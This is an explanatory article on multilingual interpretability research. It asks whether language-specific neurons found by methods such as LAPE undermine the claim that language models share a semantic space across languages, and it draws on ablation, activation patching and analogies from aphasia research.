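# Language-specific and modality-specific neurons, and whether they refute a shared semantic space in language models

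## What does the claim of a shared semantic space say?

Large language models usually process many languages with one set of parameters, and some process images and sound with it as well. The semantic hub hypothesis proposes that inputs with the same meaning end up near one another in a single shared space, mostly in the model's middle layers, whatever their language or modality (kind of input). Other research has found language-specific neurons, which are units that respond mainly to one language. Switching them off can impair the model's performance in that language but not in others. Whether these neurons count against a shared space depends on what the hypothesis claims, and readers have interpreted it in quite different ways.

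### How a model turns text into predictions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token starts as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and this addition depends only on the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it.

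After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 nats and a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 4. Damage to a language often means that the loss on text in that language went up.

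Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and it is made of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote its output as a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming vector and b is a constant. Neuron i has two vectors that stay fixed after training. The key kᵢ determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vᵢ is what it adds to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation aᵢ. Of these three, only aᵢ changes with the input. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, f turned negative numbers into zero, so a neuron was either off or on to some degree. The model had 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers, and a typical input switched on between 10 and 50 per cent of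 a layer's neurons. For each of 160 sampled neurons, graduate students looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and found a recognisable pattern, such as phrases that end in a time range.

Newer models compute the activation as a product of two terms, a design known as gating. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write the same sum for these models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. But a gated activation can be negative, so it is less clear what it means for the neuron to "fire".

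### Reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens interprets a hidden state from a middle layer by applying the unembedding to it, as though the layer were the last one, and listing the tokens that score highest. It needs no training, but it misses a good deal. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the lens can't detect anything in a hidden state that is at right angles to the token vectors, even if later layers depend on it.

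To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they switch a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts, and record what gets worse. This is imprecise because a prompt has many properties at once and ablation does harm if the part matters for any of them, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, save a hidden state, and copy it into a run on a target prompt. If the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the target is "The Colosseum is in", and the copy changes the answer from Rome to Paris, then the copied state carried the landmark. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, researchers can look for where the model stores the language of the prompt.

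Finally, steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model is running, to change the output in a chosen way, for instance to make the text more cheerful.

### The hypothesis and its two tests

The idea grew out of an odd result from the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 short translation prompts, such as one asking for the Chinese word for French "fleur". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing sensible in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70 it mostly showed the English word ("flower"), and the Chinese word took over only in the last ten. The researchers proposed a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, because English made up about 90 per cent of the training text. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and starts again from there.

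*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ordinary text and other kinds of input, and took its name from a hub-and-spoke model of the human brain. Under the hypothesis, early layers map every input into one space, middle layers compute there, and late layers turn the result back into words of the required language. The spokes are the parts that serve only one language or modality on the way in or out. The paper contrasts this with a model that divides its hidden-state space into disjoint subspaces, one per data type, and processes each separately.

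The formal statement is more modest than this picture. Take an English sentence s, its Chinese translation t, and an unrelated Chinese sentence u. With h for the hidden state, the hypothesis is that

sim(h(s), h(t)) > sim(h(s), h(u))

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Wu and colleagues chose a relative test because absolute similarities are hard to interpret in a space of thousands of dimensions. Note which sentences it compares. Both t and u are Chinese. The inequality could hold even if every Chinese sentence lay closer to every other Chinese sentence than to its own English translation.

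A second claim is that when a model has a dominant training language, the shared space is anchored in that language. For example, when an English-dominant model reads the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the hidden states in its middle layers should lie closer to the English token "write" than to the Chinese token with the same meaning. The logit lens tests this directly because it gives a probability for each token.

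### What the experiments found

For the first test, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 professionally translated English-Chinese sentence pairs. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters: the English-dominant Llama-2 and Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has a fairly balanced mixture of languages. They put each sentence into a template ending in "This represents" (or the Chinese equivalent) and took the hidden state of the last token. In all four models, these hidden states were more similar for translations than for mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

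In the conference version of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), the raw similarity of translations rises above 0.8, but it exceeds the similarity of mismatched pairs by at most about 0.25. Unrelated sentences are therefore already quite similar in these layers, so high raw similarity alone is weak evidence of shared meaning.

Matching pairs are also more similar than non-matching pairs when text is paired with images or sounds, but the difference is much smaller. It stays at around 0.05 or below for 1,000 captioned photographs in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and for 1,000 labelled sound clips in the audio model SALMONN. A smaller gap is expected because an image and its caption are not exact equivalents. The gap is still notable because nobody explicitly trained these models to make the two similar. But the evidence here for a shared space across modalities is considerably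 weaker than the evidence for one across languages.

Shared vocabulary could explain some matches, so Wu and colleagues controlled for it in two comparisons. Arithmetic expressions with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", had more similar representations than expressions with different values. The researchers also compared English sentences with formal notation for who did what to whom, and swapped the two names in the notation to make a false match with exactly the same words. The sentences' representations were still closer to the true match than to the false one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

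The anchoring claim held in the models that had a dominant language. When Llama-3 read 1,000 Chinese passages, it gave the English continuation a higher probability than the Chinese one from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2 the pattern reversed, and the intermediate representations of English text were closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM showed no dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM had still passed the translation test, so a model can have a shared space without anchoring it to English or any other dominant language.

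Later work supports this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines a small GPT-2 model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features were active for the widest mixture of languages in layers 5 and 6 and for fewer languages in earlier and later layers, the same pattern as in English-dominant models. Anchoring seems to be a matter of degree. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), the more multilingual Aya-23-35B passed through English words less often than Gemma-2-27b.

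Similar hidden states might be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues steered the model. They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 of Llama-3, scaled it up, and added it while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. They repeated this with the equivalent words in the text's own language. An automatic classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations.

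| Text | No steering | Towards negative, own language | Towards negative, English | Towards positive, own language | Towards positive, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.159 ± 0.026 |
| Chinese | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.161 ± 0.029 | 0.153 ± 0.034 | 0.179 ± 0.032 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten random seeds. Wu and colleagues conclude that English words steer about as well as native ones. That is fair, but neither steers very well. Every shift from the English words is smaller than the spread between seeds, and the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" made Chinese text less positive when the aim was to make it more positive.

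Their other interventions are more convincing. In sums such as "4=1+3", a vector built from English number words made the model write a number one smaller and then complete the sum correctly ("4=1+2+1") in more than 90 per cent of 846 cases at the best setting. In Chameleon, they overwrote one of two colours in an image with a vector made from English colour words. The model then named both the new colour and the unchanged one correctly in over 80 per cent of 48 cases at the best layer. Later layers can evidently use content that arrives in English form while the model is processing arithmetic or an image.

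### Three strengths of the claim

"Models have a shared semantic space" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

The weakest version of the claim is relative closeness, in which inputs that match in meaning lie closer together than inputs that don't. The inequality expresses this version, which Wu and colleagues assert explicitly.

A stronger claim is that the same components process meaning for every input. Wu and colleagues make part of this claim. They hypothesise that models "represent and process" different data types in a shared space, and their interventions are meant to show that the model uses it. But they intervened on whole hidden states, not individual neurons, and the closeness of two hidden states does not determine which neurons are active. A neuron responds to x · k, and its key can give weight to language as well as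 meaning. It might respond to lemons in Chinese text but not in French, even though the two hidden states are close together.

The strongest claim is that the middle layers carry no trace of language or modality. Wu and colleagues do call the hub "modality-agnostic", which invites this reading, but neither of their tests could establish it. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a meaning part m and a language part g, at right angles to each other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) consider a decomposition of this kind in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In terms of dot products, the two sides of the inequality become

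m(s) · m(t) + g(English) · g(Chinese) and m(s) · m(u) + g(English) · g(Chinese)

and the language term is the same on both. It cancels, however large it is. A model could keep a very strong mark of language in every hidden state and pass.

Taken literally, the no-trace claim can hardly be true of a model that answers Chinese questions in Chinese. Each layer works only from the previous layer's hidden states, so if these held no information about the language at any position, later layers could not recover it. Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states from a prompt that asked for "book" in Italian into one that asked for "lemon" in Chinese. When they copied at any of the first dozen or so layers of Llama-2 7B, the model still gave the Chinese for lemon. When they copied at a layer from 12 to about 16, it produced "limone", the Italian for lemon, and at later layers it produced "libro", the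 Italian for book. The hidden state therefore held the output language before it held the concept, and continued to hold it afterwards. Language and concept look separable in this task, but that does not mean language is absent. Wendler and colleagues had also allowed for this, since states in their concept space also carry information about the target language.

Most of the stronger readings come from other writers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) finds that English sentences and their translations share the most nearest neighbours in the middle layers, and infers "language-agnostic semantic processing" from this, which goes from closeness to shared components. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its model Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". This claim is also about processing, but "sometimes" allows for exceptions. In *Where Are Language-Specific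 Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) expect that in language-agnostic layers, a string that could be either Spanish or Portuguese should look no different from one that is plainly Spanish. This is close to the no-trace claim, and they cite Wu and colleagues among the work they derive it from.

An older description avoids the problem. According to *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), earlier research on machine translation had suggested that jointly trained models use a partially shared space that language identity and similarity still help to organise. Such a space can satisfy Wu and colleagues' inequality and still keep languages separate.

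## What would a selective neuron have to show to count against it?

If a neuron matters only for French, French may have its own store of meaning, but the neuron might instead help the model read or write French. Neurologists have long faced a similar problem, because brain damage often impairs one ability and spares a closely related one. One of their theories, the hub-and-spoke model, makes predictions about such damage.

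### The brain model predicts selective damage

Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues (2017) review the hub-and-spoke model of human knowledge in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*. The spokes are areas of cortex that each handle one kind of information, such as how things look, how they sound or how people use them. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, connects the spokes and encodes which things are similar in meaning, even if they look or sound different.

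Damage to the hub should therefore harm knowledge of all kinds, as it does in semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes shrink. Patients do poorly with words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch, and when they speak, draw or use objects (Lambon Ralph, 2014, *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*). Simple knowledge of numbers is the main exception.

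Damage to a spoke should have narrower effects. People with word deafness have trouble understanding spoken words, but they can still retrieve what they know about the same things when they read the word or see a picture, because the concept is intact and they have lost only one way of reaching it.

Lambon Ralph also describes an experiment that produced mild versions of both effects in the same healthy volunteers. Magnetic stimulation of the anterior temporal lobe slowed the naming of animals and man-made objects equally. Stimulating a parietal area that encodes how to handle objects slowed only the naming of man-made objects, mainly those that people can manipulate.

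So selective damage doesn't count against a hub, because the theory predicts it. But the theory doesn't predict that damage to the hub itself will affect everything equally. Lambon Ralph notes that such damage tends to affect words more than pictures, because words, unlike pictures, have an arbitrary relation to their meanings. By analogy, ablating a shared part of a language model might hurt one language more than another simply because the model had learned that language less well.

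Units inside the hub can also be partly selective. Lambon Ralph and colleagues discuss a computer model in which hub units have stronger connections to nearby spokes. Units in the centre of the hub contributed equally to all tasks. Units near the visual spoke also contributed to every task, but somewhat more to visual ones, such as naming pictures.

The analogy has limits. In the brain theory, the hub and spokes produce a concept together, so damage to a spoke can remove some knowledge of tools. In the version that Wu and colleagues propose for language models, the spokes only carry content in and out. A neuron that held meaning for French alone would fit their version poorly, although the brain theory could accommodate something like it. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain has a hub. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*,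 Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) contrast the hub-and-spoke theory with a "distributed-only" view, which has no hub.

### People who lose one language

Aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) in bilingual people is a closer parallel to language-specific neurons. In *Selective deficit of second language*, Ibrahim (2009) tested a biology teacher who grew up speaking Arabic and learned Hebrew from the fourth grade. After a haemorrhage in his left temporal lobe, he scored 7 out of 10 for naming in Arabic and 3 in Hebrew, and 7.8 and 5.5 for comprehension. Ibrahim attributes the difference to damage to the man's vocabulary, not to his system of meanings.

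But it doesn't follow that Hebrew had a separate place in his brain. Both languages had suffered, and he had learned Hebrew later. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with an injured knee who can walk normally but can't run. Both activities depend on the knee, but running demands more of it. Hebrew may likewise have demanded more of a system that served both languages.

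A large gap between languages is also not the usual outcome. According to *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology*, the most common pattern is parallel recovery, in which the languages recover equally relative to their levels before the injury. When one language is more impaired, the cause may be a problem of control. *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia* (2026) stresses the mechanisms that select one language, inhibit the other and switch between them. A person who can no longer select Hebrew will do badly on a Hebrew test even if their knowledge of Hebrew is intact.

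### Double dissociation and its limits

Neuropsychologists try to rule out the knee explanation by looking for a double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite deficits. If one patient loses Hebrew but keeps Arabic, and another shows the reverse, then one language being more demanding can't alone explain both cases.

For language models, the equivalent evidence is a damage matrix. This is a table with a row for each language whose neurons researchers ablate and a column for each language they then test. Each cell gives the harm, usually as a rise in prediction loss. If ablating the French neurons harms only French, ablating the Chinese neurons harms only Chinese, and so on, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, and every pair of languages shows a double dissociation.

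Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist who defined double dissociation in 1955, thought conclusive proof required it. Davies (2010) argues in *Double Dissociation* that going from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation. Separate modules are a good explanation of opposite deficits, but how good depends on what else could produce the deficits.

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Some damage impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that both kinds of word used the same connections, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections,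 which feed activity back into the network. Abstract words depended more on the connections running forward from the spelling.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They trained ten versions of it on 80 words and copied each one ten times, giving 100 simulated patients. Then they removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they cut connections from spelling to meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words, so damage to a single set of connections could produce opposite deficits. When they cut the recurrent connections instead, almost all the patients did worse on concrete words.

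This is a low bar for a double dissociation, since a few of 100 noisy results will often go in the unusual direction. Juola and Plunkett (2000) make the same objection in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network had only one mechanism, and they argue that its apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve.

Chance is less of a worry with language-specific neurons, as long as researchers choose the neurons before measuring the damage from ablating them. They can also ablate many random sets of the same size to see how selective the damage can get by chance.

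Plaut's explanation is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model's tokenizer cuts Thai words into many fragments and leaves most English words whole. Neurons that assemble words from fragments would matter far more for Thai, and a damage matrix might make them look like Thai neurons. Yet they would also assemble a rare English surname from its fragments. Before calling them language-specific, researchers would have to test them on English text that the tokenizer also breaks up.

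### Two toy networks

Even if a neuron passes these checks, a selective deficit does not show what the neuron does. Two toy networks, invented here for illustration, help to distinguish the possibilities.

Network 1 has a shared store of meaning. Reader A turns text in language A into meaning, and reader B does the same for language B. Both readers feed the shared store, which computes the answer and passes it to writer A or writer B.

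Network 2 has the same readers and writers but two stores. Reader A feeds only store A, and reader B feeds only store B. Each store can pass its answer to either writer, so this network can also answer a question in one language with a sentence in the other.

There are four tasks. In A-to-B, for example, the question is in language A and the answer should be in language B.

| Part removed | Network | A-to-A | A-to-B | B-to-A | B-to-B |
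| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A | both | fails | fails | works | works |
| Reader B | both | works | works | fails | fails |
| Writer A | both | fails | works | fails | works |
| Writer B | both | works | fails | works | fails |
| Shared store | 1 only | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Store A | 2 only | fails | fails | works | works |
| Store B | 2 only | works | works | fails | fails |

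Most damage matrices use same-language tests, the A-to-A and B-to-B columns. In those columns, language A fails and language B works whether the network loses reader A, writer A or store A. A perfectly diagonal damage matrix is therefore compatible with both networks.

Cross-language tests distinguish writers from readers and stores. Without writer A, the network can still answer questions in language A as long as the answer is in B, but without reader A or store A, it can't answer them in any language. A task whose answer isn't in any language, such as choosing a numbered option, can serve the same purpose.

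It also helps to read the answers marked wrong. A network might keep writer A but lose the switch that selects it, and it would then give the right answer in language B. A test that accepts only answers in A would score this the same as losing the writer.

The results in the table also depend on how the networks are wired. If each store in Network 2 could feed only its own writer, and cross-language tasks required translating from one store to the other, removing store A would leave only the B-to-B task working.

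Only Network 1 has a part whose removal breaks all four tasks. In a real model, though, ablation can break everything for reasons unrelated to meaning, for instance by disrupting a computation used for every token. Brain research controls for this with non-semantic tasks that are just as difficult, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that these do not engage the anterior temporal lobes. Similarly, ablating a semantic hub should harm a task such as copying random letters much less than it harms semantic tasks.

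### Telling a reader from a separate store

Reader A and store A have identical rows in the table, so no combination of these four tasks can distinguish them. The difference is that the reader comes before the store. Researchers know which layer a neuron is in, but they don't know in advance at which layer the model stops reading and starts processing the meaning.

Activation patching can help find that point. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. The reader turns the word into the meaning "hot", and the store turns this into "cold". Researchers could copy a hidden state from this run into another run whose task is only to repeat a word. If the second run produces "hot", the state came from before the store made this change, and if it produces "cold", the state came from after. By repeating this at each layer, researchers could locate the store and see whether the neurons for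 language A come before it or belong to it. The results are harder to interpret in real models, since a copied state may carry the instruction as well as the word.

A simple version of copying states between languages can't tell the two networks apart, though it seems like a more direct test of sharing. In a second experiment with their "book" and "lemon" prompts, Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the word to be translated, which was German in the source prompt, from a given layer onwards. When the copying started at any layer up to 15, Llama-2 7B gave the Chinese for "book". Either a shared store or a German store that could feed a component that writes Chinese would explain that result.

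They therefore averaged the states for the same concept from five prompts, which gave the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They argued that if each language had its own form of the concept, the average should mix those forms and be hard for the model to translate. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages did not raise it. Averaging across languages also helped in other models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

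This is good evidence against concepts so closely tied to a language that averaging destroys them, but weaker evidence against Network 2. If each store read from its own set of directions in the hidden state, at right angles to the others, the average would still contain every language's version of "book" at reduced strength. Each store could recover the same concept, and their agreement might make the answer more reliable. One of the five source words was in Chinese, the language of the answer. The experiment also used simple concepts, most of which exist in many languages, and Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

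### What would count against each claim

Relative closeness, the weakest of the three claims about a shared space, is about whole hidden states. It would be in trouble if, in the middle layers of a model that was good at both languages, translations were no closer together than unrelated sentences. Selective neurons can't easily bring that about. Suppose that some neurons fire only for Chinese. They add a vector n(t) to the hidden state of the Chinese translation t and n(u) to that of the unrelated Chinese sentence u. In terms of dot products with the English sentence s, they change the gap between the matched and mismatched pairs by

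h(s) · n(t) − h(s) · n(u)

If the neurons add the same vector to every Chinese sentence, this is zero. To reverse the inequality, they would have to push Chinese sentences away from their own translations in particular. Researchers can check this by comparing the hidden states, without ablating any neurons.

The claim that the middle layers carry no trace of language is far easier to refute. One neuron in those layers that reliably responded to Chinese text, but not to French text with the same content, would be enough, even if ablating it did no harm. The content has to match because a neuron that responds to Chinese place names will fire more often for Chinese text without representing the language.

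Selective neurons matter most for the claim that the same components process meaning for every input. Evidence against it would have to look like store A in the toy example:

- The neurons are in layers where the model is already working on the meaning, and patching confirms this.
- Ablating them harms tasks that start from language A, whatever form the answer takes, and largely spares tasks that start from language B.
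- The harm is greater than for random sets of neurons of the same size, and it doesn't disappear when the texts are matched for content and for how finely the tokenizer splits them.
- Other neurons do the same work for language B.

Neurons that met only some of these conditions could still be readers, writers or partly selective units in a shared hub. If they met all of them for one kind of content, such as facts about food, that would show a separate store for that content, but the model might still share the rest. The case for Network 2 would be stronger if researchers also found no part of the middle layers that meaning depends on in every language. But this would be weaker evidence, because a shared store with spare capacity could keep working after losing many of its neurons.

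## How are language-specific neurons found?

Building a damage matrix requires a list of neurons for each language, and researchers compile these lists in several ways. Nearly all the methods involve running the model on text in different languages and finding neurons whose activations differ by language. The methods use different criteria for what counts as a difference, and the resulting lists overlap surprisingly little.

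### Counting how often a neuron fires

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran Llama-2 on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens for each language. A neuron fires on a token, by their definition, if its activation is above zero. Its activation probability pₖ is the fraction of tokens in language k on which it fires. Dividing each probability by the total gives shares that add up to one:

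qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

The LAPE score is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₗ ln qₗ)

The score is low when one or two languages account for most of the total. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 per cent of French tokens but only 3 per cent of English and 3 per cent of Chinese tokens. These probabilities add up to 0.66, so the shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the entropy is about 0.37 nats. Equal rates in all three languages would give the maximum, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

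The score depends only on the ratios between the rates, so a neuron that fires on 0.6 per cent of French tokens and 0.03 per cent of the others also gets 0.37, though it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In Llama-2 70B that threshold was 0.515, so the neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Of the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest scores, up to 1 per cent of all neurons in the model. They assign each selected neuron to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

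The 1 per cent is a chosen cutoff, so LAPE would return about as many neurons from a model in which no neuron was very selective, provided enough of them passed the filter.

Llama-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, and LAPE identified about 23,000 of them as language-specific. English had only 836, while the other six languages each had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the model. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average neuron on the list belongs to 1.5 languages, and the term "language-specific" fits the list only loosely.

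### Treating each neuron as a language detector

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) measured how well a neuron's activation alone identifies the language of a text. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's activation over the tokens of each text, and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average.

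They score the ranking by its average precision. For French, they find the proportion of texts that are French from the top of the ranking down to each French text, then average the 500 proportions. A neuron scores 1 if every French text ranks above all the others, and about 0.09 if every French text ranks below them. If its activation is unrelated to French, it scores about 0.17, because one text in six is French.

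Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron that is always less active for French identifies French just as reliably as one that is always more active. They tested the selected neurons by fixing them at values typical of a target language and letting the model write without a prompt. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, fixing the top 1,000 produced the target language in 55 per cent of texts on average, fixing the bottom 1,000 in 59.5 per cent, and fixing both in 92.7 per cent. For Chinese, fixing only the top neurons produced the language in 1 per cent of texts, while fixing only the bottom ones produced it in 89 per cent.

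This method always selects 2,000 neurons per language, so it can't show whether English has fewer than French. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* also argues that the method leaves unclear how many neurons to take from each end of the ranking. The paper instead ranks neurons by a single measure of their correlation with the language.

Kojima and colleagues found that no two languages shared more than 5 per cent of their neurons. In one small model, Chinese and Japanese shared only 27 of their 2,000 neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues found an overlap of about 25 per cent in Llama-2. The models differ, but the low overlap is also partly a product of Kojima and colleagues' method, which counts Japanese texts as errors when Chinese is the target. A neuron that responded equally to both languages and to no others would score only about 0.5 for each, and a neuron that responded to only one of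 them would score higher for that language.

### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. It discards the size of the activation and treats all negative values alike. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), published in September, uses the whole range. For each neuron it builds a histogram of the activations in each language, and then measures how far the histograms of two languages, k and k′, overlap:

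S(k, k′) = ∫ min(ρₖ(v), ρₖ′(v)) dv

Here ρₖ(v) is the density of the activation value v on text in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a neuron's activations on English text are below −0.1 and the other 20 per cent are between −0.1 and 0. For French, the figures are 10 and 90 per cent. Adding the smaller figure from each band gives an overlap of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the neuron separates the two languages fairly well. LAPE would miss this neuron because its activation is never positive in either language.

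With seven languages, every neuron has 21 such overlaps. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It keeps the neuron if that overlap is below a threshold, which was about 0.40 in Llama-3.1 8B. The neuron is labeled single-language if the smaller group contains one language, and multi-language otherwise.

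In Llama-3.1 8B, this produced 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons out of about 459,000. The table compares them with the neurons that LAPE selected in the same model. A multi-language neuron appears in the count for each of its languages.

| Language | LAPE | Single-language | Multi-language | Multi-language neurons as a share of the new method's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
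| English | 61 | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| French | 822 | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |

The first correction is that English has three times as many neurons here as under LAPE. Replacing their activations with averages from the other languages clearly damaged the model's English, while doing the same to the 61 English neurons found with LAPE had almost no effect. So English has its own neurons, and the low count in Llama-2 may partly reflect how LAPE identifies them.

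About 70 per cent of the 188 neurons labelled English have a negative average activation on English text. The average across all 188 is 0.05 for English and 0.69 for the other languages. Many are therefore active for the other six languages and nearly silent for English. The method labels them English because English is the smaller group, but "any language except English" would describe them equally well. LAPE can't select a neuron like this, because one that fires equally often in six languages and never in the seventh has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, which is close to the maximum of 1.95.

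A steering experiment supports the second description. The researchers gave the English neurons values typical of other languages while activating the neurons of a target language. The model switched from English to the target language in 75 per cent of cases when they changed the English neurons with a negative average, against 15 per cent when they changed those with a positive average. The neurons with a positive average worked better for switching into English.

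The second correction is that most neurons associated with Chinese are shared with other languages. Of the 403 such neurons, 376 (93.3 per cent) are shared, 232 of them by Chinese and Japanese alone, and only 27 separate Chinese from all six other languages. Most are also shared in two other models, SmolLM3-3B (88.1 per cent) and Qwen3-4B (83.4 per cent). LAPE labels 715 neurons as Chinese without indicating this overlap, although switching them off also harms Japanese.

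### What the label depends on

Whether a neuron counts as French depends on which other languages it is tested on. Suppose researchers add Spanish to the three-language example, and the neuron that fires on 60 per cent of French tokens also fires on 60 per cent of Spanish tokens. Its entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.88 nats. Although the model hasn't changed, the neuron may now drop off the list of language-specific neurons, or stay on it as a neuron for both French and Spanish.

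In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1 8B. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total, and Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. In a study that included Swedish but no other Scandinavian language, many of those 290 neurons could have appeared specific to Swedish.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly. It calls a neuron language-specific only if it fires often in exactly one language, and language-related if it fires often in several but not all. This rule gives 1,814 language-specific neurons and 2,716 language-related ones in Llama-3.1 8B for the seven languages in the table. Only 28 of the language-specific neurons are specific to English.

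The zero threshold is another convention. In models with gating, LAPE uses only the gate, the first of the two terms multiplied to give a neuron's activation. If the gate is positive but the second term is negative, the neuron counts as firing even though it subtracts its value vector from the hidden state. Using the sign of the product instead doesn't solve the problem, because in Llama-3.1 8B and SmolLM3-3B the product is positive about half of the time in every language. Firing rates therefore hardly distinguish languages. Even with the gate alone, a neuron that fires on 95 per cent of French tokens and 50 per cent of English and Chinese tokens has an entropy of about 1.05 nats, close to the maximum for three languages.

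The choice of text also affects which neurons are found. Wikipedia articles in different languages are not translations of one another, so a neuron that responds to a subject can be mistaken for a language neuron. Kojima and colleagues used texts from two datasets of translated sentences, which makes this mistake less likely. Zhang and colleagues wanted neurons that take part in reasoning, so they recorded activations on answers to maths problems in ten languages. Their list might therefore omit neurons that the model uses to write about history in French.

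Many neurons' language labels seem to depend more on the writing system than on the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compares the neurons LAPE selects for text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages with those it selects for the same text in the Latin alphabet. The two sets typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) below 0.3, and almost none of the neurons for romanised text were also English neurons. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the neurons selected. Shuffling the words within each sentence made much less difference, with the similarity often staying above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

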